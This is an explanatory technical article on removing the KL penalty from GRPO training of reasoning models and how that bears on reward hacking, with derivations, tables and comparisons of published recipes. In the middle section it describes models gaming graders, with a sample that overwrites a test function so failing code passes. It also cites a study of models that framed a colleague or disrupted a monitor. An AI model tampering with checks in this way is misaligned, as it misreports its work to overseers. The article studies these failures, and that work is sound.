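# Dropping the KL Penalty in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models, and the Risk of Reward Hacking

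## What the KL penalty is and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For years, developers also applied a penalty that grew as the model's behaviour moved away from that of a frozen copy, usually one from the start of training. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which it uses to measure that difference. In 2025, several training recipes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, left out this penalty.

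Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. A model that stays close to that behaviour will mostly avoid exploits it almost never produced at the start, so removing the penalty may make those exploits more common. Whether it does depends on how the penalty works inside the algorithm and on what counts as a hack.

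### One step of GRPO

Many of these recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied to a much larger model. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training changes. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible response.

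A training step starts from a prompt $q$, such as a programming problem. The training code stores the current policy as $\pi_{old}$ and samples a group of $G$ responses from it, $o_1$ to $o_G$. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each response $o_i$ gets a reward $r_i$. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For example, a test suite might give 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails.

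GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87. A passing response is therefore reinforced more strongly when fewer others pass, whether it solved the problem or tricked the tests. When all 16 get the same score, every numerator is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the policy update.

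The algorithm then changes $\theta$ to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the groups of responses drawn for them. The ratio $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i|q)/\pi_{old}(o_i|q)$ compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability when it was sampled. The clip function returns $\rho_i$ unchanged between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer endpoint outside that range. Combined with the minimum, this clipping means that the objective stops increasing once a good response's probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value, or a bad one's falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value.

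The remaining term is the KL penalty. $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model, the frozen copy. $D_{KL}$ is the policy's divergence from it, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty. The formula treats a response as a whole, while the version in *DeepSeekMath* applies the same ratio and clip to each token (a word or piece of a word).

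Even recipes that kept the KL penalty have used very different values of β. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.0001 for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. The highest of these values is 400 times the lowest, so two models trained "with a KL penalty" can be under very different amounts of restraint.

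### The divergence worked out by hand

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, an honest solution and an exploit. The reference model gives the honest solution 99% and the exploit 1%. Suppose training has brought the policy to 50% each. With natural logarithms,

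$$D_{KL} = 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} = -0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61$$

Nearly all of the cost comes from the exploit, which the policy now produces fifty times as often as the reference model would. The same sum for other stages of drift, with the penalty at two of the published coefficients, gives:

| Policy's probability of the exploit | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.04 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
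|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.065 | 0.0016 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 0.184 | 0.0046 |

Swapping the two distributions in the 50% case changes the divergence from 1.61 to 0.64. GRPO puts the policy first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how this order makes the penalty large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. An exploit that was rarer at the start therefore incurs a larger penalty, though the logarithm keeps the increase modest. If the reference model had given the exploit one chance in a million, making it ten thousand times rarer, the divergence at 50% would be 6.2, less than four times as large.

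No one can carry out this sum over every response a real model might write, so training code estimates it from the sampled ones.

### Why clipping does not replace the penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage large changes to the policy, so a recipe that drops one still has the other. Clipping compares the policy with $\pi_{old}$, which the training code refreshes at every step, while the penalty compares it with $\pi_{ref}$, which stays fixed.

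In the two-response example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2, the value that Zeng and colleagues used, and suppose each step raises the exploit's probability by the full 20% that clipping allows. The probability starts at 1%, rises to 1.2%, then 1.44%, and passes 50% at the twenty-second step. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each step, but the policy can still move any distance over enough steps. A penalty with a fixed reference model applies at every step to the policy's total distance from that model, and it grows as the policy moves further away.

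In practice, clipping is even looser. It removes the incentive to go past the range but doesn't prevent it. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy only once per batch of samples, and $\rho_i$ equals 1 at that update, so the clip has no effect. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which leaves room for an elevenfold increase. *DeepSeek-R1* cites performance and stability as the reasons for tuning $\varepsilon$, since too low a value cuts off the learning signal from many tokens and too high a value can make training unstable.

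The penalty limits total drift only if the reference model stays frozen, and sometimes it does not. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Its pure reinforcement-learning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, so the divergence returned to zero about 25 times. The penalty therefore limited drift within each 400-step stretch, but not total drift from the starting model.

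### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates reasoning models. In *Lecture 10*, a companion to the textbook, Lambert traces it to work on sequence-generation models by Jaques and colleagues in 2017. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they would prefer.

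A reward model is reliable on text similar to its training data. On less familiar text, its scores can be close to arbitrary, and a strong optimizer will find outputs that it scores too high. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The KL penalty kept the policy near the reference model, where the scores were still meaningful. *DeepSeekMath*, which trained against a learned reward model, describes reducing over-optimization of the reward model as the penalty's standard purpose.

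According to Lambert, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence in the first RLHF work on language models, in 2019, and used a controller to adjust β to meet it. The controller raised β by at most 2% per update when the policy had drifted past the target, and lowered it when the policy fell short. Later practice moved to a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, to no penalty.

By then the source of the reward had also changed. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models, citing the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training. It instead used rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. Such rules don't become less accurate as the policy's prose gets stranger, but they can still have loopholes that the policy can exploit.

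### A response that rewrites its own test

Consider a hole that a researcher could easily leave by accident. In the experiments of *Steering RL Training*, a model solves LeetCode programming problems, and the grading code calls a function named `run_tests()` that contains the test cases. The grader's version loads first and the model's code runs after it, so a response can define a function of the same name and replace the original. A minimal response of this kind looks like this:

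```python
class Solution:
    def shortestPath(self, grid):
        return 0        # wrong for almost every input

def run_tests():        # replaces the grader's function
    pass
```

A response could hack the grader by overwriting `run_tests()` so that nothing failed when the grader called it, which earned the full reward for correctness. The prompt mentioned the function's name in passing but gave no hint that a response could overwrite it. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. After training, the model hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems, compared with roughly 0% for a model trained the same way without the loophole.

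The proxy reward is the score used in training, such as whether the call to `run_tests()` succeeded. The true reward is the score that would reflect the intended task, such as whether the code passes the real tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a hack as a response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In its setup, the model gets a number puzzle in one file and the test for it in another, and may edit both. Because the puzzle is arithmetic, the researchers can compute the true reward exactly, and they keep it out of training.

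In *Steering RL Training*, another 14% of responses solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the test function. The definition doesn't count these as hacks, because their true reward is 1, but the policy had still learned to tamper in around 93% of cases.

What counts as reward hacking is even less clear in ordinary software work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that obtained the published fix for a bug they had to repair and based their patch on it. The patched code can be good, but the agent didn't work out the repair from the bug report, and a true reward based only on the finished code would not reflect that.

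### Onset, hack rate and spread

"More reward hacking" can mean several things, which do not always change together. The hack rate is the share of responses that earn the proxy reward through an exploit, at a given point in training or in a later test. Onset is the training step at which the hack rate begins a sustained rise. The rise must be sustained because some models learn an exploit and then stop using it. Some runs have no onset. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on their puzzle, only two learned to hack.

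The same study shows why onset needs to be measured separately from the final hack rate. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned small models on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% demonstrated a hack. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share changed only how soon the hack rate rose, so the final rates, all near 80%, don't reveal its effect. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share changed both the timing and the level, with the 5% version levelling off at about 19% and the others at roughly 45% to 52%.

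Spread is how far an exploit extends beyond the setting in which the model learned it. The narrowest form is the same trick on slightly different prompts. The 79% figure for Qwen3-4B already includes some of this, since the evaluation used names for the test function that the model had not seen in training. Khalifa and colleagues found a wider form, in which models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on standard coding benchmarks. The widest form is misbehaviour unrelated to code. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models in programming environments with three known exploits, one of which ends the program before the tests can run. They then tested whether the models would, for instance, frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system. Hacking was common across their runs, but the wider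 misbehaviour was uneven and hardly increased in GPT-OSS-120B, so a high hack rate is weak evidence of wide spread.

Does removing the KL penalty make reward hacking start earlier, and does it increase its spread? The cleanest way to test either is to compare two runs with the same model, environment, learning rate and clipping, one with β above zero and the other with β = 0, but few published experiments do this.

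## Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty, and which kept it or brought it back

The developers who set β to zero in 2025 wanted models that reasoned better. The most influential of them treated reward hacking as a weakness of learned reward models, which they no longer used. Two papers released four days apart in March 2025 made the arguments that later recipes repeat. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training system that ByteDance and its academic partners built and tested on a 32-billion-parameter model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects two biases in how the original weights responses and questions.

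### The arguments for dropping it

Yu and colleagues explain in one short paragraph why they removed the KL penalty. They write that RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from its initial state. A model that learns to reason at length can end up far from that state, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

Their results suggest why they wanted the model to move far from its starting point. Early in training, it almost never checked or reconsidered its earlier steps. Later it did both, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from near zero to 50%. A KL penalty discourages such a change because it depends only on how far the policy's probabilities have moved, whether the model has learned to check its answers or to exploit the reward.

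*Learning When to Think* (2026) makes the same argument about a more specific skill. Its model had to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely did, and a KL penalty tying it to the starting model would have discouraged this. Exploits are also rare in the starting model, so dropping the penalty makes them easier to learn too, and only the reward is left to favour good behaviour over bad.

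In RLHF, the KL penalty kept the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model could score reliably. Reasoning recipes usually replace the reward model with a rule-based verifier, and Liu and colleagues argue that this eliminates the concern about the policy drifting to unfamiliar text.

They also point to the memory and computation the penalty requires, since the reference model is a second network that has to process every sampled response. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100 processor. For small teams, this can be reason enough to drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, was trained on two H100s without the penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in memory.

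Finally, Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the KL term may improve performance, citing separate work by Hu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' own experiments don't test this, because they all set β to zero.

### The assumption about the checker

The argument for dropping the KL penalty when rewards are rule-based holds only if the checker correctly scores whatever responses the policy learns to write. But a rule can be wrong from the start about responses that the initial policy almost never writes.

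The grader that let a response overwrite `run_tests()` had such an error from the first training step. The error hardly mattered while hacks were rare, but it came to dominate training as the policy produced more of them. So a shift in the policy's responses can also matter for a rule-based grader, if the grader makes its mistakes on unusual responses.

The assumption was close to true in DAPO's experiments. Yu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and they rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, they changed a problem whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ to ask for $k + m + n$, where the original answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, so the new answer was 19. The checker compared the model's final answer with the stored one. Responses could not run as code and interfere with the checker, so the main way left to earn an undeserved reward was to reach the right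 number by guessing or faulty reasoning.

Even there, Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting.

Later recipes also dropped the penalty but changed the checker. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write outputs of up to 128,000 tokens and followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. They found that rules were prone to misjudging complex answers, so they used a generative verifier, a language model that checks whether an answer matches the reference. This is a narrower job than rating a response's quality, so such a verifier is probably harder to fool than a typical reward model. However, it is still a learned scorer, and the reason for dropping the penalty was that there wasn't one.

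*GLM-5* (2026) also drops the KL term in its reasoning stage, to speed up improvement. This stage covers mathematics, science, code and the use of external tools, with judge models or evaluation systems assigning a reward of 0 or 1. For a later, more general training stage, the developers warn that one type of learned reward model is especially vulnerable to reward hacking. They combine that type with rules and language-model judges, which changes the reward but doesn't limit how far the policy can drift from the reference model.

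*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented models, defends removing the KL penalty most directly. It calls the removal common practice, citing DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GLM-4.5, and says that it allows freer updates and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". The passage gives no comparison with a run that kept the penalty. The claim also applies to a mixed reward, since about a fifth of the 104,869 training prompts were general chat, for which a language model scored responses from 0 to 1, sometimes without a reference answer.

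The Olmo team later extended the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 to 2,300 steps, which gives a partial check for over-optimization. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. These gains on separate benchmarks suggest that the model was not severely over-optimized in those areas. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges chat responses, the score fell from 78.6 before reinforcement learning to 74.2 at the first release and 69.1 after the extension. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gained slightly on the same test. The decline might reflect over-optimization against the chat judge or a shift of emphasis towards other skills. Either way, it can't be attributed to dropping the penalty without a matching run that kept it.

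### What the performance ablations isolate

An ablation removes or adds one component at a time to find out what it contributes. DAPO includes one, and it is easy to read as evidence for dropping the penalty. The starting point, which Yu and colleagues call naive GRPO, scores 30 on AIME 2024. They then add their techniques cumulatively:

| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (naive GRPO) | 30 |
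| Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| A higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| A gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| Averaging the loss over tokens instead of responses | 42 |
| Skipping prompts where every response succeeds or every one fails | 50 |

No row in the table isolates the KL term, and the paper does not specify whether the baseline included it. Its removal is either combined with one of the other changes or, if the baseline already lacked the penalty, not tested at all. So the table gives no evidence that dropping the penalty contributed to the 20-point gain.

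Comparing separate recipes doesn't do much to isolate the penalty's effect either. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with β at 0.001 and reached 27.2% on AIME 2024, against DAPO's 50%. But they used about 8,000 problems to DAPO's 17,000, limited responses to 8,192 tokens rather than 20,480, and left out several of DAPO's techniques. Their result is close to the 30% that Yu and colleagues got from naive GRPO.

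Their experiments weaken the argument that the penalty must be removed so that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point. Mistral-Small-24B, also trained with β at 0.001, went from almost never verifying or backtracking to doing so in about half its responses, and its average score across mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.6 to 49.6. The small penalty evidently did not prevent a large change in behaviour. That is also a reason to doubt it as a safeguard, because an exploit that was rare at first might become common in the same way if it earned as much reward.

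*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, compares GRPO with β = 0 and β = 0.0001, changing only the penalty. Its discussion reports the effect on entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. Without the penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The small penalty reduced this collapse, as did a higher clipping limit and an entropy bonus. Low entropy can stall GRPO because near-identical responses earn the same reward and so provide no learning signal. The discussion gives no accuracy figures for the comparison, so it doesn't show how the penalty affected performance.

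*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing a KL term with β = 0.04 made GRPO collapse in controlled experiments with models trained from scratch, when the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely earned. Error grew during training instead of shrinking. This result is easy to misapply because those models had no pretrained starting point to serve as a reference, so the KL term measured divergence from the policy that had produced the current samples. Like clipping, it limited movement away from recent data, not from a fixed reference. The language-model runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used a coefficient of 0.001 for both of the methods compared, so they don't test the penalty.

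Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested clipping more cleanly in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removing it from GRPO while keeping the KL penalty. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems. Without clipping, all three had slightly higher average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. These small models therefore didn't need clipping when the penalty was kept, but the comparison didn't test whether they needed the penalty.

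### Other changes that came with it

Recipes that dropped the penalty usually changed other parts of GRPO at the same time, and some of those changes could also affect reward hacking. In DAPO, Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

The same allowance applies to an unlikely exploit. In the two-response example, the exploit needs 22 steps to pass 50% under a limit of 0.2, 16 under DAPO's limit, and 12 under the limit of 0.4 in *Scaling Up RL*. These are the fastest rises the limits would allow in a simplified case, not forecasts. Still, a hack that appears early under DAPO can't be blamed on the missing penalty alone, because the higher limit may also have contributed.

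Liu and colleagues made a change that may have the opposite effect. Their method, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, a lone success among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.73 for each success when four pass. Without the division, the values are 0.94 and 0.75, so the lone success counts a quarter more instead of more than twice as much. If that success is an exploit on a problem that the model can't yet solve, Dr. GRPO reinforces it less relative to successes on easier problems. *Olmo 3* and *Aryabhata 2* both adopted this change and removed the penalty.

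*UloRL* restrained the model even less. Du and colleagues calculated the probability ratio so that it always equalled 1, so clipping never took effect. To control entropy, they stopped training on tokens the model already predicted with high confidence whenever entropy fell below a target. Their version of Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 70.9% to 85.1% on AIME 2025. A model can therefore make large gains on mathematics without a KL penalty or working clipping, at least when something else keeps its responses varied.

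### Why NVIDIA's researchers kept it

NVIDIA's ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, kept the KL penalty when the trend was to drop it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ProRL addresses a stall that sets in after a few hundred steps, when the policy has moved so far from a fixed reference model that the penalty outweighs the reward. Dropping the penalty would solve this, but ProRL instead periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

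*Scaling Up RL*, a separate NVIDIA report that uses the same approach, explains why the penalty seemed worth keeping. The researchers accept that models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn to reason, but think this justifies dropping the penalty mainly for base models, which have had no fine-tuning on worked examples. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and found that a small penalty helped to stabilise training and sustain entropy.

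Other developers don't follow this distinction, though it is sensible because a policy that starts out competent can lose more by drifting. Zeng and colleagues kept the penalty while training base models. *Olmo 3* and *GLM-5* applied reinforcement learning without it to models that had already been fine-tuned, and *Learning When to Think* did the same with a distilled model.

There is also an apparent contradiction over exploration. *Learning When to Think* removed the penalty because it limits exploration, and *Scaling Up RL* kept it partly because it encourages exploration. Rewriting the divergence shows how both can be right:

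$$-D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = H(\pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{ref}]$$

Here $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's entropy, and the other term is the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the reference model. The penalty therefore rewards both variety and responses that are likely under the reference model. This helps a policy that is narrowing too early to keep using familiar approaches, but it hinders a policy when the task requires responses that the reference model rarely produced.

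The NVIDIA run also shows the limits of a small penalty. With β at 0.0001, the model at one stage began repeating its answers and failing to stop, which made its responses suddenly longer. The developers changed the reward to penalise responses that didn't end properly. Over the whole run, the model still improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding.

### Settings and stated reasons

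Public evidence about current practice comes from developers who publish their recipes, which may differ from what the leading closed laboratories do. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues complained that the key technical details of the best reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, were concealed. Du and colleagues found that missing hyperparameters made part of Kimi k1.5's method hard to reproduce.

DeepSeek-R1, which many open recipes set out to reproduce, kept a KL penalty with β at 0.001. *Logic-RL* (2025), an early project that trained models with rule-based rewards, also kept one. *ReviewGuard* (2026), one of the most recent published recipes, trains a model to assist with scientific peer review and uses a much stronger penalty than the others.

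| Date | Recipe | KL setting | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | *Logic-RL* | Kept | Follows GRPO in putting the term in the loss |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | Removed | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start |
| March 2025 | Dr. GRPO (Liu and colleagues) | Removed | Rule-based verifier; saves memory and computation |
| March 2025 | SimpleRL-Zoo (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.0001 up to 14 billion parameters, 0.001 above | Limits deviation from the reference model |
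| 2025 | ProRL | Kept, with reference resets | Resets stop the accumulated penalty from stalling training |
| July 2025 | *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001, with reference resets | Entropy, stability, less overfitting to spurious rewards |
| July 2025 | UloRL (Du and colleagues) | Removed | Follows DAPO |
| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Removed | None stated |
| December 2025 | *Olmo 3* | Removed | Common practice; freer updates |
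| February 2026 | *GLM-5* | Removed | Faster improvement |
| May 2026 | *Aryabhata 2* | Removed | Not enough GPU memory |
| June 2026 | *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | Prevents over-optimization |
| August 2026 | *Learning When to Think* | Removed | Room to explore new behaviour |

None of the stated reasons for keeping the penalty uses the term "reward hacking", although preventing it was once a standard reason. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which covers training with a learned reward model, identifies reward hacking as the problem the penalty prevents.

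NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to "spurious reward signals", which is close to an argument about reward hacking. But the report describes reward hacking as a problem with learned reward models that verifiable rewards avoid, and it justifies the penalty mainly on grounds of entropy and stability. *ReviewGuard* is the clearest example of a paper that keeps the older reasoning. It cites over-optimization as its concern and uses a coefficient a thousand times as large as NVIDIA's.

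## What the penalty can and cannot prevent in theory

ReviewGuard's developers and NVIDIA's researchers both say the penalty guards against over-optimization or overfitting, though they use very different values of its coefficient, β. How much protection a given β offers can be partly calculated by solving for the policy that scores best under the penalised objective and checking how often it uses an exploit. Real training may never reach that policy, but the solution shows which exploits add less reward than the penalty takes away.

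### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective adds up the reward of every response $y$, weighted by its probability, and subtracts the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

The probabilities have to sum to 1. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y|x)$ to zero. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes this route and arrives at

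$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging shows that $\log\pi(y|x)$ equals $\log\pi_{ref}(y|x) + r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant, $\lambda/\beta - 1$. The constant is the same for every response and affects only the overall scale, so the solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends only on the reward, and rescales them to sum to 1. With a pass/fail reward, the factor is 1 for a response that fails and $e^{1/\beta}$ for one that passes. The passing factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.04.

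The formula leaves out clipping, uses the raw reward instead of GRPO's advantages, and assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. Real training breaks all three assumptions, so the formula gives a point of comparison for real runs but doesn't predict their results.

### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives their odds under the best policy:

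$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as under the reference model. A correct answer and an exploit that passes the checker both get a reward of 1, so whatever the value of β, the penalty can preserve the reference model's preference between them but cannot shift the odds further toward the correct answer.

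*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter. It changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their relative probabilities. Exploits therefore make up the same share of accepted responses as they do in the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the filtered model. Sampling from it is equivalent to sampling repeatedly from the reference model and keeping only the responses that pass.

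### The price of an exploit

An example shows what this means for the coefficients in published recipes. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.0009 under the reference model. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack at this rate before training. The exploit earns a reward of 1, and a failed response earns 0.

A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.0009)$, or about 7.0 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). At β = 0.02, the penalty subtracts 0.14 from the reward, leaving 0.86.

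Whether the exploit wins depends on what else could earn the reward. On a problem where no correct answer is reachable, always using the exploit beats staying at the reference model until β reaches about 0.14, which is 1 divided by 7.0. The best policy can also use the exploit only some of the time. If the reference model produces accepted responses with probability $A$, Dymetman's formula for the share of accepted responses at the optimum is

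$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The table applies it to this exploit and to one that starts at one in a billion, again with no correct answer within reach.

| β | Exploit that started at 0.09% | Exploit that started at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.02 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.04 | about 100% | 99% |
| 0.05 | about 100% | 33% |
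| 0.1 | 95% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 12% | less than 0.0001% |

The second exploit is 900,000 times rarer than the first, but a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, only about three times that of the first. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.41 of reward, and the exploit raises net reward until β reaches about 0.048. Even *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, one of the higher published values, would be too low to prevent that gain. ReviewGuard's 0.1 would be high enough, but it would leave the more common exploit in 95% of responses.

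GRPO can directly reinforce only responses that it samples, which makes the rarer exploit unlikely in practice even without the penalty. With 16 responses per prompt, an exploit at 0.09% appears in about one group in 70, while one at one in a billion appears in about one in 60 million. The rarer exploit would have to become more common as a side effect of other training before the reward could reinforce it.

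Suppose correct answers to the problem have a probability of 0.12 under the reference model. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer relative to each exploit are the same as under the reference model, so the more common exploit makes up 0.0009 / 0.1209 of accepted responses, or about 0.7%. The rarer one makes up about eight in a billion. These shares are the same for every β above zero.

The low shares depend on the problem being fairly easy. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the more common exploit would make up 90% of accepted responses. A stronger penalty would reduce the number of accepted responses, correct ones included, but not the exploit's share of them. Exploits should therefore be concentrated in problems that the starting model rarely solves.

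In *Steering RL Training*, the model ended up hacking on about 79% of the evaluation problems. Either correct answers were rarer than exploits in the reference model's responses to most problems, or training did something other than filter those responses and the filter result doesn't describe it.

### Why β = 0 is different from a very small β

When β is exactly zero, the objective is the average reward alone, so the policy has no reason to keep the reference odds. Every policy whose responses all pass gets the same score. As Dymetman points out, a policy that always gives one accepted response scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all of them. A policy that produces only exploits also scores as well as one that produces only correct answers.

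With any β above zero, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference model's mixture. At zero, the result depends on the path that training takes. Li and colleagues give the path for the simplest case, in which the policy has a separate parameter for each response and follows the exact gradient of the reward. For two responses that both pass,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

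where $V$ is the policy's current pass rate. The more probable response gains on the other, and the gap keeps widening until everything passes.

This can work for or against an exploit. If the correct answer is a single response with probability 0.12, its lead over an exploit with probability 0.0009 grows, and the exploit's share falls below the 0.7% that the penalty would preserve. If the 0.12 is instead spread evenly over 1,000 differently worded solutions, each has a probability of 0.00012. The exploit, if it always takes the same form, is then 7.5 times as likely as each of them, and its lead grows. Dropping the penalty therefore favours whatever the model already produces in a consistent form, whether or not that is an exploit.

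*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of GRPO that groups responses into recurring strategies. Without a penalty, the correct strategy that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones. An exploit that always passed would displace them too if it started out more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse but doesn't remove it, and it needs careful tuning.

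Real training doesn't follow the equation exactly. Li and colleagues note that with Adam, the optimizer most developers use, an exploit that starts out less likely than the correct answer can become more likely. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one problem changes the odds on others, an effect Li and colleagues found in an experiment with multiplication problems.

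A small penalty may not restore the reference odds either. Dymetman trained a toy model on sequences of three tokens, with a checker that accepted the nine sequences whose first and last tokens matched. The model's predictions depended only on the previous token, so it could not represent the ideal mixture. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine accepted sequences, and at β = 0.1, on just one. Weakening the penalty produced a narrower policy here, although it would have moved the best unrestricted policy closer to the reference model's mixture of accepted sequences.

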